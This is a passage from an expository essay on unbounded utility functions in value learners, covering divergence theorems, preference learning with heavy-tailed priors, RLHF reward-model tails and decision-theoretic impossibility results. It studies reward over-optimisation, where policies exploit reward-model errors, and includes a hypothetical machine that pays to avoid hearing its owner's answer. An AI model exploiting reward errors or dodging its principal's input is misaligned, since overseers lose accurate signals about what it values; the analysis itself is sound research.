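De Blanc points out that the 2009 theorem covers only utility functions defined on perceptions, and compares this to assuming that a person cares about perceiving their family and not about the family itself. For other utility functions, the expectation may or may not exist, depending on the function.

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* gives a reason to expect the same result for utilities defined on the world. It models the universe as a running program, part workspace and part real, and assumes that value is proportional to the number of happy lives. Consider a program that hard-codes everything the agent has observed, specifies a number *m*, uses the workspace to compute a vastly larger number f(m), and then creates f(m) long and happy lives. Its length is a constant plus about log₂ *m* bits, so its probability is roughly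 proportional to 1/m. The expected value therefore includes the sum of f(m)/m over all *m*, which diverges.

The essay admits that the split between workspace and reality is odd metaphysics. It suggests dropping the assumption about happy lives and letting the program search for any universe of provably high utility, but that search might simulate minds that suffer. These are real gaps in the proof, but they give a designer little reassurance. In *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen (2012) wanted an agent that could not gain by tampering with its own inputs, so Mennen defined utility over the agent's actions and the program that runs the world. Mennen noted that the sum might not converge if utilities were unbounded, and assumed a bound.

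An uncomputable utility function can also avoid the divergence. De Blanc's example values a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The construction needs a program to find high-utility perceptions, but no program can certify that a sequence is more complex than some large number. De Blanc says every policy has a finite expected utility under this function, even though the function is unbounded.

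Whether the expectation in this example is finite depends on the prior. If program number *i* gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ, as in de Blanc's illustration, the expectation is finite, because the complexity of what program *i* produces grows only about as fast as the logarithm of *i*. If each environment instead gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity, the sum contains the terms K × 2⁻ᴷ, and their total is infinite. An uncomputable utility function doesn't guarantee a finite expectation, since the 2007 theorem also covers any uncomputable function that stays above a computable, unbounded one. A machine also cannot evaluate an uncomputable objective exactly, which makes it awkward to learn.

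De Blanc also suggests considering fewer environments. Admitting only environments that need very little computation for each observation would not be enough. Such an environment can still simulate a program, one step per observation, and have the owner say "thank you" at each step until the program halts, and then "stop". The number of thanks equals the program's running time, and the longest finite running times of short programs also outgrow every computable function. Limiting the machine's lifetime would work if there are finitely many possible perceptions, because there would then be only finitely many histories, and each utility hypothesis would have a highest value.

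Bounding utility guarantees convergence under any prior, and de Blanc thinks it may be the simplest approach. Arguments from axioms of preference, which do not involve computability, also support it. For a value learner, a single bound has to cover all the utility hypotheses.

### Penalising hypotheses for what is at stake

Someone attached to unbounded utility can adjust the probabilities instead. A leverage penalty lowers the prior probability of a hypothesis in proportion to how much the agent could affect if it were true. For an environment with weight *w*, let *s* be the gap between the highest and lowest expected utility that any policy achieves there. Divide *w* by 1 + s, discard environments where the gap is infinite, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the difference between two policies in that environment contributes at most

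w × s/(1 + s) < w

and since the original weights sum to 1, the total difference is finite in any order of adding.

A 1/N penalty on the probability of being able to save N lives has to be combined with a penalty for complexity. If the probability were only proportional to 1/N, every N would contribute the same amount to the expectation and the sum would diverge. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 isn't enough either, because they would shrink on average as N grows, but a few simple, gigantic numbers could still have probabilities far above 1/N.

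De Blanc's theorem implies that any prior which covers every computable environment, and gives a computable, unbounded utility function a finite expectation, must fall below every computable floor. Anyone who wants all three therefore needs a penalty of roughly this kind. If the absolute value of utility has a finite expectation under the prior, the expectation stays finite after the agent conditions on any evidence of positive probability. It also stays finite under any mixture of finitely many such priors.

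The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a reason for assigning such a low probability. If the fate of N people depends on one person's decision, only a few of the N can be in that person's position, so anyone should start out thinking it very unlikely that they are one of them. Evidence can still make large stakes believable. Suppose 10⁸⁰ future lives depend on the 10¹¹ or so humans who have lived so far. This lowers the prior odds by a factor of about 10⁶⁹, which evidence can offset by doubling the odds 229 times. Ordinary experience of being a human on Earth may well provide that much evidence.

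For a googolplex of lives, the odds would have to double more than 10¹⁰⁰ times, and no lifetime of observation could provide enough evidence for that. Suppose physicists find a simple law that fits every measurement and implies that our descendants could support a googolplex of people. However good the data are, an agent with the penalty must reject the law or deny that anything done today affects those people.

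One reply is that the agent would still act sensibly. With a probability near 1/N and stakes of N, evidence a billion times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false raises the hypothesis's contribution to the expectation about a billionfold, whatever N is. The agent would respond to the discovery in proportion to the evidence while believing that the discovery is almost certainly false. That is better than ignoring it, but it suggests that the penalty should apply to the utility function rather than to the probabilities. Dividing a weight by 1 + s and then multiplying by the utility gives the same product as keeping the weight and dividing the utility by 1 + s. The agent therefore makes the same choices as one with ordinary beliefs whose utilities have been squeezed into a bounded range within each environment, but its beliefs are worse.

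Hanson's rationale would answer this if it showed that the low probabilities were accurate, but it has gaps. It concerns the chance of being in a pivotal position and doesn't count against the universe being enormous. In an enormous universe, vast numbers of people may face ordinary decisions like ours and reason as we do, so the stakes of our decisions could be enormous without anyone being in a pivotal position. The rationale also relies on counting agents, and *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* notes that this seems to tie moral worth to agency, since otherwise one could describe worlds full of beings who matter but never decide anything. The "thank you" hypothesis includes only one owner and one machine, so there is no large group of agents in which the machine's position would be rare.

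*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends low probabilities on different grounds. Its test case is the Pascal mugger, a stranger who demands your wallet and claims the power to do astronomical good or harm. The essay takes it as obvious that refusing is not irrational, and holds that the most promising justification is extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It concedes that penalising large utilities would still leave some long shots worth taking. The mugger is a favourable case because a person making such a claim gives us grounds for suspicion that a well-tested physical theory does not.

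In a value learner, the stakes in an environment also depend on which utility hypothesis is right, so the penalty must apply to pairs of environments and hypotheses. The machine's factual and moral beliefs then depend on each other. Evidence that the world is very large would count against hypotheses under which size matters, even though the size of the world is not evidence about whether size matters.

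### General utility functions for AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an agent with a Solomonoff-style prior. The agent maximises its expected total reward, discounting later rewards so that the total stays finite. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces this total with a general utility function on histories of actions and perceptions.

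Wyeth and Hutter first have to deal with hypotheses that stop making predictions. Some programs in AIXI's mixture produce a few observations and then nothing, and no algorithm can filter all of them out. The probabilities of the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. One reading treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, so finite histories need utilities too. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. They then use the Choquet integral, which for bounded utilities equals the lowest expected utility among all the probability distributions compatible with the hypothesis's predictions.

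The two readings can recommend different actions. In one example, action 1 always yields a reward of 1, while action 2 yields 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. The reward at step *t* is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, so always taking action 1 has value 1. If the end of the interaction is read as death, always taking action 2 has value 2/3. If it is read as ignorance, the worst possible continuation still gives 1 at every step, because the example has no lower reward. Always taking action 2 then has value 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

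Wyeth and Hutter assume that utility is never negative so that values are well defined. This excludes infinity minus infinity but would still allow an infinite value. They also assume finitely many possible actions and perceptions and a continuous utility function, so that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means that two histories must have close utilities if they agree for long enough. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first taking some action at step *t*, waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing.

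Boundedness follows from Wyeth and Hutter's assumptions, although they do not list it as one. Suppose utilities were unbounded above. There are only finitely many possible first steps, so utilities must be unbounded among the histories that begin with at least one of them. Repeating this argument for each later step gives an infinite history whose every finite prefix has continuations with arbitrarily high utility. Continuity requires the utilities of those continuations to converge to a single finite number as the prefix grows, which is impossible. The "thank you" hypothesis violates continuity at such a history, because *n* thanks followed by "stop" are worth *n*, but endless thanks are worth zero.

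Dewey's value learner fits this framework if we treat the inner sum of the formula, the weighted average of the utility hypotheses for a given history, as a single utility function. That average must then be continuous, and hence bounded. If the hypotheses disagree about a history, the machine's weights on them must also settle as the history unfolds. If evidence kept shifting the weights back and forth between shelving by author and shelving by subject forever, the average could be discontinuous even though every value lay between 0 and 1. Each policy would still have an expected utility, but there might be no best policy.

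## What preference data can and cannot do to extreme hypotheses

A value learner can also gather evidence about the utility hypotheses themselves, most simply by asking someone to choose between two options. If the owner of the books keeps choosing shelves arranged by author, hypotheses that favour arranging them by subject become less probable. Noisy answers never reduce a hypothesis's probability to zero, and even a large number of them often won't make extreme values improbable enough for the average to exist. This is because a hypothesis under which the stakes are enormous predicts the owner's choices just as well as one under which they are modest.

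### The likelihood of a choice

The usual statistical model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a reward and assumes that the chance of someone preferring *a* to *b* depends only on the difference *r* between the two rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ)

This is the logistic function. It equals 1/2 when the rewards are equal, 0.88 when *r* is 2, and 0.99995 when *r* is 10.

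Let *r* be the reward of shelving by author minus the reward of shelving by subject, and suppose the owner chooses author. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density at each value of *r* by the chance of that choice given *r*, then rescales the result. For large positive *r* the chance is almost exactly 1, whether *r* is 10 or ten billion, so the posterior tail on that side is the prior tail multiplied by a constant. For large negative *r* the chance is about e^(−|*r*|), which shrinks faster than any inverse power of |*r*|, so this one choice makes that tail much thinner.

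Further answers for "author" don't help. After *n* of them, the machine has multiplied the prior density by the *n*th power of the logistic function, which also tends to 1 as *r* grows, and divided by the probability of getting *n* such answers. That probability falls as *n* grows, so extreme positive values become more probable. With the prior in the next example, a thousand such answers in a row have a probability of about 4%, so they make extreme positive values about 23 times as probable as they were at the start.

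### One answer at a time

Suppose the machine's prior for *r* is a Cauchy distribution, with density

p(r) = 1 / (π(1 + r²))

The prior on *r* has a bell-shaped density like a Gaussian's, but its tails shrink only as fast as 1/r². As in the Aquila game, multiplying the density by *r* leaves an infinite area on both sides of zero, so the mean is undefined even before the machine collects any preference data.

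After one answer for author, the area on the negative side is finite but the area on the positive side is still infinite, so the mean is plus infinity. After one answer each way, the likelihood is the product of the two probabilities, which is less than e^(−|r|). The mean is therefore finite, and by symmetry it is zero. The table compares this prior with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1.

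| Owner's choices | Mean of *r*, Cauchy prior | Mean of *r*, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | undefined | 0 |
| 1 for author | +∞ | 0.41 |
| 1 for author, 1 for subject | 0 | 0 |
| 100 for author | +∞ | 3.4 |
| 99 for author, 1 for subject | 4.7 | 3.2 |

Under the Cauchy prior, one dissenting answer in a hundred lowers the mean from infinity to 4.7. Under the Gaussian prior, the same answer lowers it from 3.4 to 3.2. The Gaussian mean is finite whatever the owner chooses, because the likelihood never exceeds 1 and multiplying by it therefore cannot make a finite area infinite.

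The dissenting answer thins the tails only because the Bradley-Terry model treats mistakes as vanishingly rare when the difference in reward is large. The book-shelving machine mishears one answer in ten, so a more realistic model puts the chance of hearing "author" at 0.1 plus 0.8 times the logistic function. That chance always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so each answer can reduce the weight of an extreme value by at most a factor of ten, and both tails keep their Cauchy shape. The mean stays undefined after any number of answers, in any mixture.

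### Perfectly separated data

A learned reward usually depends on many features of an option. If it is a weighted sum of them, the Bradley-Terry model becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, worked out when the posterior means of the weights exist in such regressions.

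Posterior means can fail to exist when the data are separated, which happens when some weighted sum of the predictors sorts the observations perfectly by response. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a study tries to predict who has an infection, and every infected subject is over 25 and every uninfected one is under 25. With independent Cauchy priors on the coefficients, the posterior mean of a coefficient exists if and only if its predictor is not a "solitary separator". A solitary separator is a predictor that is never negative for one response and never positive for the other, so it sorts the data on its own. Ghosh and colleagues count a mean as existing only if it is finite, so a mean of plus infinity does not exist by their definition.

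The theorem is stated for regressions with an intercept, which comparison models normally lack, but the mean fails in the same way in the bookshelf example. If the owner always chooses the arrangement with more red spines at eye level, raising the weight on red spines never makes any of those choices less likely. With a Cauchy prior on that weight, the posterior therefore keeps the prior's heavy upper tail, and its mean is infinite.

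A multivariate Cauchy prior, which makes the coefficients dependent on one another, requires stricter conditions for the posterior means to exist. None of them exist if the data are completely separated, and all of them exist if there is no separation at all.

Separation is common enough in practice to matter. Ghosh and colleagues examined a heart-scan data set with 22 yes-or-no features and a training set of 80 patients. Two of the features were solitary separators. With each feature's average subtracted before fitting, neither was a solitary separator, because the prior on the intercept then applied to a different quantity. So whether a posterior mean exists can depend on how an analyst codes the data.

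In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2008), Andrew Gelman and colleagues recommended the Cauchy prior as a default for routine use, partly because it always gives answers, even under complete separation. The answers they reported were posterior modes, the most probable values, which a long tail does not affect, whereas a value learner must use the mean.

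A program that estimates the mean by random sampling will return a number even when the mean is undefined. In one simulation, Ghosh and colleagues generated 30 data points with a solitary separator and drew a million samples from the posterior. The running average settled quickly under a Gaussian prior and diverged under the Cauchy prior. For separated data, they recommend a prior with lighter tails, such as a Gaussian or a Student-t distribution with more than one degree of freedom. These priors have finite means, so the posterior means are finite too.

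### What choices leave open

Even if a prior gives each comparison a finite mean, the average over everything that might happen may not be finite. Any finite set of answers concerns finitely many outcomes. If two utility hypotheses agree on those outcomes, as amplifications can, the answers don't change their relative weights, however much the hypotheses differ elsewhere. For example, no number of questions about shelving will distinguish a hypothesis that values only the order of the books from one that adds the payoffs of a Pasadena game on the daughter's coin.

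Choices also don't determine the zero or the unit of utility. The zero is arbitrary because only differences in reward enter the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula sets the unit by assuming a certain amount of randomness in human choice. Doubling every reward makes the predicted choices more consistent, but if the randomness doubles too, the predictions stay the same. A large *r* therefore shows that someone chooses consistently, not that they have a lot at stake. For example, nearly everyone would pick a clean cup over a chipped one every time, even though the choice makes little difference to their lives.

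If the person never errs, choices between sure outcomes reveal only the order of their preferences. Choices between lotteries also reveal the relative distances between outcomes. Suppose the person is indifferent between having the books shelved by subject for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of shelving by author and a 70% chance of finding them on the floor. Then every utility function that represents these preferences must have shelving by subject 30% of the way from the floor to shelving by author. But a hypothesis and its amplifications rank all lotteries in the same order, so even a complete record of such choices cannot distinguish them.

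Lotteries can, however, thin the tail for a particular outcome. Suppose leaving the books on the floor has a value of 0, shelving them by author has a value of 1, and *x* is a prize of unknown value u(x). The owner can choose either shelving by author for certain or a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of *x*, with the books left on the floor otherwise. The certain option's expected value is higher by 1 − u(x)/1,000,000. If the owner refuses the lottery, the Bradley-Terry likelihood of that choice shrinks exponentially with u(x) once u(x) is well above a million. If the prior also rules out *x* being worse than books on the floor, the mean of u(x) becomes finite, even if the prior has a Cauchy-shaped upper tail. If the owner accepts the lottery, the upper tail stays as it was.

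Preference data can do little better than this, and each prize has to be tested separately. An unbounded utility function has further outcomes better than *x*, and testing whether one of them is worth a trillion means asking about chances of around one in a trillion. People have little practice with such questions. However many they answer, some bounded function and some unbounded one will agree on every outcome they were asked about.

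### The same difficulty in economics

Even a Gaussian prior is safe only if the designers know how wide to make it. As Ghosh and colleagues note, a Student-t distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, and the Cauchy distribution is the case with one degree of freedom. If a designer puts a Gaussian prior on *r* but is unsure of its variance, some distributions over that variance will therefore give *r* Cauchy tails.

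Economists met this problem in models of risky consumption. A standard utility function for consumption *c* has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), meaning that a person's attitude to gambling a given percentage of their consumption doesn't depend on how rich they are. Its formula is

U(c) = −c^−(γ−1) / (γ − 1)

for a degree of risk aversion γ above 1. This has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit, since utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. If the logarithm of consumption is Gaussian with a known variance s², the expected loss is finite and grows with the variance like exp((γ−1)²s²/2).

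Now suppose the variance is unknown and people learn about it from *n* past observations. The likelihood of those observations under a very large *s* falls roughly like 1/sⁿ, so the data thin the tail, unlike a run of unanimous choices. But the loss grows exponentially in s², which is faster than any power of *s*, so the expected loss is infinite for every *n* unless the prior itself makes large variances extraordinarily improbable. John Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) describes the existence of expected utility in this setting as fragile because it can depend on the distributions of the random variables and on prior information.

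*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) bases an argument about climate policy on the same mechanism. Experience includes too few extreme events to estimate their probabilities precisely enough to keep the expected value of an extra unit of consumption finite. Weitzman roughly estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "wildly uncertain". To get a finite answer, Weitzman introduced a parameter, similar to the value of a statistical life, for the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of extinction. The cost-benefit analysis depends critically on that parameter, which no data in the model determine.

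The result became known as the Dismal Theorem. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem's conditions exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. A later reply, *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016), derives conditions on the utility function under which expected utility stays finite even with heavy-tailed risks. An economist can choose to model with such a function, but a value learner would have to rule out every hypothesis that fails the conditions.

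### Tails in learned reward models

The most widely used preference learners rely on a single reward model instead of averaging over utility hypotheses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train this model, a neural network that scores a language model's responses, to fit people's comparisons. They then train the language model to get high scores, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far its distribution of responses has moved. The reward model's errors can still have long tails.

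In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as the sum of true utility and an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, a broader usage that includes many distributions with a finite mean. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average scores with almost no KL penalty and no more true utility than the original model. One such policy raises the probability of scores above a high threshold *t* to c/t, which raises the average score by about *c*. The penalty is at most about c/t times the logarithm of the inverse of those scores' original probability. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the penalty approaches zero as *t* increases. If the error and the utility are instead independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening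 the penalty raises true utility without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the scores of two reward models. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, Starling 7B-alpha's scores looked approximately normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, a smaller model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. They point out that a network with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores technically have a maximum. Any one network therefore has a finite expected score, but this doesn't guarantee a common bound across an infinite collection of candidate reward functions.

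Later measurements mostly agree that scores are light-tailed on ordinary responses. These measurements cover how one model's scores vary across responses, while the posterior means above concern how the value of one response varies across hypotheses.

- *BEACON* (2025) reports that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal, with occasional low outliers.
- Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, sampled 5,000 scores at a time from a Skywork model and found that the upper tails followed a Gaussian closely even when the rest of the distribution was irregular.
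- *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. None of the four distributions was quite Gaussian, and all were skewed towards low scores.

Light tails in the scores reveal little about utility, because the same ranking is compatible with much lighter or heavier tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, raised the size of each score to a power as high as ten while keeping its sign, which preserves every ranking but makes the tails far heavier. When they trained language models on the transformed scores with a KL penalty, their ratings from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed. They also found heavier tails when they searched for responses that exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

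Selecting the highest-scoring of *N* responses depends only on rankings, so no such transformation affects it, but it can still fail when scores are extreme. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when true utility is bounded and the error is independent of it, the expected utility of a response approaches the maximum as its score rises if the errors are Gaussian, but falls back to the average if they follow a power law, as if the score carried no information. In six of the 65 pairings of tasks and reward models studied, all six on a code-generation task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average.

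Gaussian scores can produce a similar failure if the spread of the errors depends on whether the answer is right. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses per problem with six reward models. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, then by their formula the highest-scoring incorrect answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about e⁸, or 3,000, samples.

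Tail estimates can also be unreliable. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted tails to the outputs of a toxicity classifier. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to make the tail much heavier, but the effect nearly disappeared with 30,000 prompts. For one language model, the fitted tail index was 1.21. An index of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which is impossible here because the classifier's outputs are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper bound, the fitted tails were light.

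## Axioms that unbounded preferences must break

People's answers rarely rule out extreme hypotheses, so a designer might keep those hypotheses and look for a different rule that ranks actions even when their expectations are infinite or undefined. Several theorems limit what such a rule could be. Each shows that a ranking with unbounded values must violate at least one of a set of conditions that seem reasonable for any ranking of lotteries.

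### Savage's seventh axiom

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Savage's agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If the agent's preferences satisfy seven axioms, P1 to P7, it chooses as though it assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every consequence, and maximised expected utility.

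The first six axioms cover acts with finitely many possible consequences, and P7 extends the theory to the rest. Wakker (2020) gives its exact form in *Fishburn’s (1970) P7 Implies Savage’s (1954) P7*: for any two acts *f* and *g* and any event E, if the agent finds *f*, given E, at least as good as each consequence *g* could have there, it must find *f* at least as good as *g* given E. The same holds with "at most as good" in both places. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn used a version that applies only when *f* is strictly better than every consequence of *g*, and Wakker proves the two versions equivalent given three of Savage's other axioms.

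Fishburn proved in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) that Savage's full set of axioms implies that utility is bounded. Savage had not known this when choosing the axioms, and added the result to the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*. One of the axioms, P7, looks harmless, since it implies that someone who prefers a bicycle to every prize in a raffle should also prefer the bicycle to a raffle ticket.

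Unbounded utility lets us construct a St Petersburg game. Under Savage's axioms, we can divide the states of the world into events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If utility has no upper limit, we can pick consequences with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and let the act *f* produce them on those events in turn. As in Hájek and Nover's argument about cancelled games, cutting *f* off after the *k*th event leaves an act with an expected utility of at least *k*. By P7 and the axiom that lets an agent ignore states in which two acts have the same consequence, *f* is at least as good as every such act. The agent therefore prefers *f* to any consequence it could have for certain.

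Let *f*⁺ be *f* with a better consequence on the first event. That event has probability 1/2, so the agent must prefer *f*⁺ to *f*. But *f* is better than every consequence of *f*⁺, so by P7 it is at least as good as *f*⁺. This contradiction shows that utility has an upper limit, and a symmetric argument shows that it has a lower one. Dropping P7 would remove the limits, but then nothing in the theory would connect expected utility with preference for acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

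The older theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern imposes no bound on utility. It takes probabilities as given and has four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive. Mixing the same third lottery into both options in the same proportion doesn't change which is better (independence). And if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and another is worse (continuity). The theory covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. The expected utility of such a lottery is always finite, so an agent can maximise the expectation of an unbounded utility function and satisfy all four axioms.

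Adding the St Petersburg game to these lotteries conflicts with continuity, which would require some small chance of playing the game, with nothing otherwise, to be worse than 10 units of utility for certain. However small that chance is, the same chance of playing a version of the game that is cut off late enough is already better than 10 units. *Bounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1967) studies a setting with infinite mixtures, which are lotteries whose prizes are infinitely many other lotteries. If all such mixtures are allowed, a St Petersburg game can be built from unbounded utilities.

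### A lottery better than itself

The theorems so far concern agents with complete preferences and numerical utilities. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction from much less. The proof assumes no utility function, and the agent's preferences need not be complete or even transitive. It uses three conditions:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
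- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an infinite sequence of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, …, each more than twice as good as the last. For example, a half chance of X₂, with X₀ otherwise, is better than X₁ for certain. A half chance of X₁, with X₀ otherwise, is also better than X₀.
- Dominance: if each of infinitely many component lotteries is better than its counterpart, the mixture of them, with the same weights, is better too.

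Consider the lottery with a 1/2 chance of X₀, a 1/4 chance of X₁, a 1/8 chance of X₂, a 1/16 chance of X₄, and so on. We can describe it as a mixture in two ways.

| Weight | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X₀ | X₀ or X₁, equally likely |
| 1/4 | X₁ | X₀ or X₂, equally likely |
| 1/8 | X₂ | X₀ or X₄, equally likely |
| 1/16 | X₄ | X₀ or X₈, equally likely |

Both columns describe the same lottery. In the second, X₀ has a total probability of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, X₁ has 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, X₂ has 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and so on. But in every row, the component in the second column is better than the one in the first, because each outcome is more than twice as good as the last. Dominance therefore implies that the lottery is better than itself, which violates antisymmetry.

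Any rule for ranking all lotteries must violate one of the three conditions, however it handles infinite sums. Adding infinite or infinitesimal numbers to the utility scale doesn't help, since the proof doesn't use numbers. The usual choice is to give up dominance by treating all infinitely good lotteries as equal or incomparable. Christiano points out that an agent that does this is indifferent even to doubling the probability of every good world.

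### Values unbounded in both directions

That way out relies on values being unbounded in only one direction. A stronger version of Christiano's result covers the case where outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. It replaces dominance with a weaker principle that compares lotteries only with a single outcome X. If every component of a mixture is at least as good as X, so is the mixture, and the same holds for "at most as good as X".

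The proof assumes that any gain can be offset by a large enough loss, and any loss by a large enough gain, even if the offsetting outcome is only half as likely. Applied to a baseline of 0 and a slightly better outcome of 1, this assumption gives the sequence of outcomes 1, −2, 7, −14, 31, −62 and so on. A lottery yields them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

First, group the outcomes in pairs from the start: 1 with −2, 7 with −14, and 31 with −62. Within each pair the gain is twice as likely as the loss, so the pairs are worth

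⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2 = 0, ⅔ × 7 − ⅓ × 14 = 0, ⅔ × 31 − ⅓ × 62 = 0

and so on. Every component is at most as good as 0, so the lottery is at most as good as 0.

Next, leave the first outcome on its own and pair the others: −2 with 7, and −14 with 31. The loss is now twice as likely as the gain, and the pairs are worth

−⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 7 = 1, −⅔ × 14 + ⅓ × 31 = 1

and so on. Every component is at least as good as 1, so the lottery is too. By transitivity, 0 is at least as good as 1, although we started by assuming that 1 is better.

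The numbers are illustrative, and the proof needs only the preferences they represent. The proof resembles the rearrangement of the Pasadena series, but an agent cannot escape it by refusing to sum an infinite series, because both groupings describe the same probabilities of the same outcomes and each conclusion follows from a principle that seems obvious on its own. The comparisons within pairs involve chances of one third and two thirds, so distrusting intuitions about tiny probabilities is no reason to reject them.

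### Plans that are sure to turn out worse

Rejecting dominance also has practical drawbacks. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) examine a similar condition, the countable sure-thing principle. It covers any division of the possibilities into finitely or infinitely many events, each with positive probability. If an agent finds B at least as good as A given each event, it must find B at least as good as A overall. If it also strictly prefers B given at least one event, it must strictly prefer B overall. With finitely many events, this amounts to Savage's sure-thing principle.

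In their example, Lin values every extra dollar equally, however many she has. She holds a ticket, A, to a St Petersburg game. A stranger in Long Beach offers to exchange it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game, B, and to add $100. The ride costs $50, so the exchange looks worthwhile and Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has already been played and pays $16. Her ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

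She would have done the same after any other result for B, since every possible prize is finite. By following her preferences at each step, Lin therefore carried out a plan that was certain to leave her $50 worse off than staying at home. Her preferences also violate the countable sure-thing principle. Given any result for either ticket, she prefers the other, so the principle would require her to prefer A to B and B to A.

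Foreseeing the change of mind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose instead that the stranger will come to Lin, tell her what *her* ticket pays, and then offer B in exchange for her ticket and $100. Lin knows that she will accept, whatever the result, and end up with B minus $100. She currently considers that worse than A minus $50, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. If she had attended and kept her ticket, she would certainly have been $50 better off. Lin could instead commit to a plan and follow it even when she no longer prefers it, but Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up on using decision theory to guide each choice.

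Giving something up to avoid information is especially awkward for a value learner, which depends on information about what to value. Suppose the book-shelving machine knows that both arrangements are good but not how good. For each arrangement separately, it assigns probability 1/2ⁿ to a value of 2ⁿ. Shelving by subject takes slightly less time, so the machine prefers it. If it asks the owner how much shelving by subject is worth, the answer will be a finite number, and the machine will switch to shelving by author. It can foresee this switch and currently considers shelving by author worse, so it will give up some of the time it would have saved to avoid hearing the answer.

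A value learner can violate the principle even if every utility hypothesis is bounded. In the earlier example where the two orders of averaging gave 1 and 0, applying the principle to the hypotheses makes the lottery exactly as good as a sure 0, but applying it to the outcomes makes the lottery strictly better. An agent that accepts both sets of conditional values cannot satisfy the principle, whichever order it uses.

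Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts the finite sure-thing principle should accept the infinite one, because the main arguments for both are the same. Violating either can lead an agent to choose plans that are sure to turn out worse, to pay to avoid information, and to reject the advice of a friend who shares its values and knows more. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are not unusual, since even someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything they might see.

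They also prove that, for agents with complete and transitive preferences over lotteries, the principle is equivalent to ordinary independence together with a condition they call Limitedness. This condition requires that no infinite sequence of lotteries has each member at least twice as good as the last, relative to a fixed baseline. Limitedness allows infinite values. Suppose Maggie prefers any chance of going to the aquarium to a certain trip to the park, and compares chances of the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy the principle, although no real-valued utility function represents them. In general, each outcome gets a possibly infinite list of bounded numbers, and the agent compares expectations entry by entry until it finds a difference. The principle thus allows one kind of good to be infinitely better than another, but rules out a finite good whose value keeps doubling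 forever.

### McGee's Dutch book

An agent with unbounded utility can also lose without facing a St Petersburg game. The philosopher Vann McGee showed in 1999 that such an agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The following bets form a simple Dutch book. Their payoffs, in units of utility, depend on when a fair coin first lands heads.

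| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
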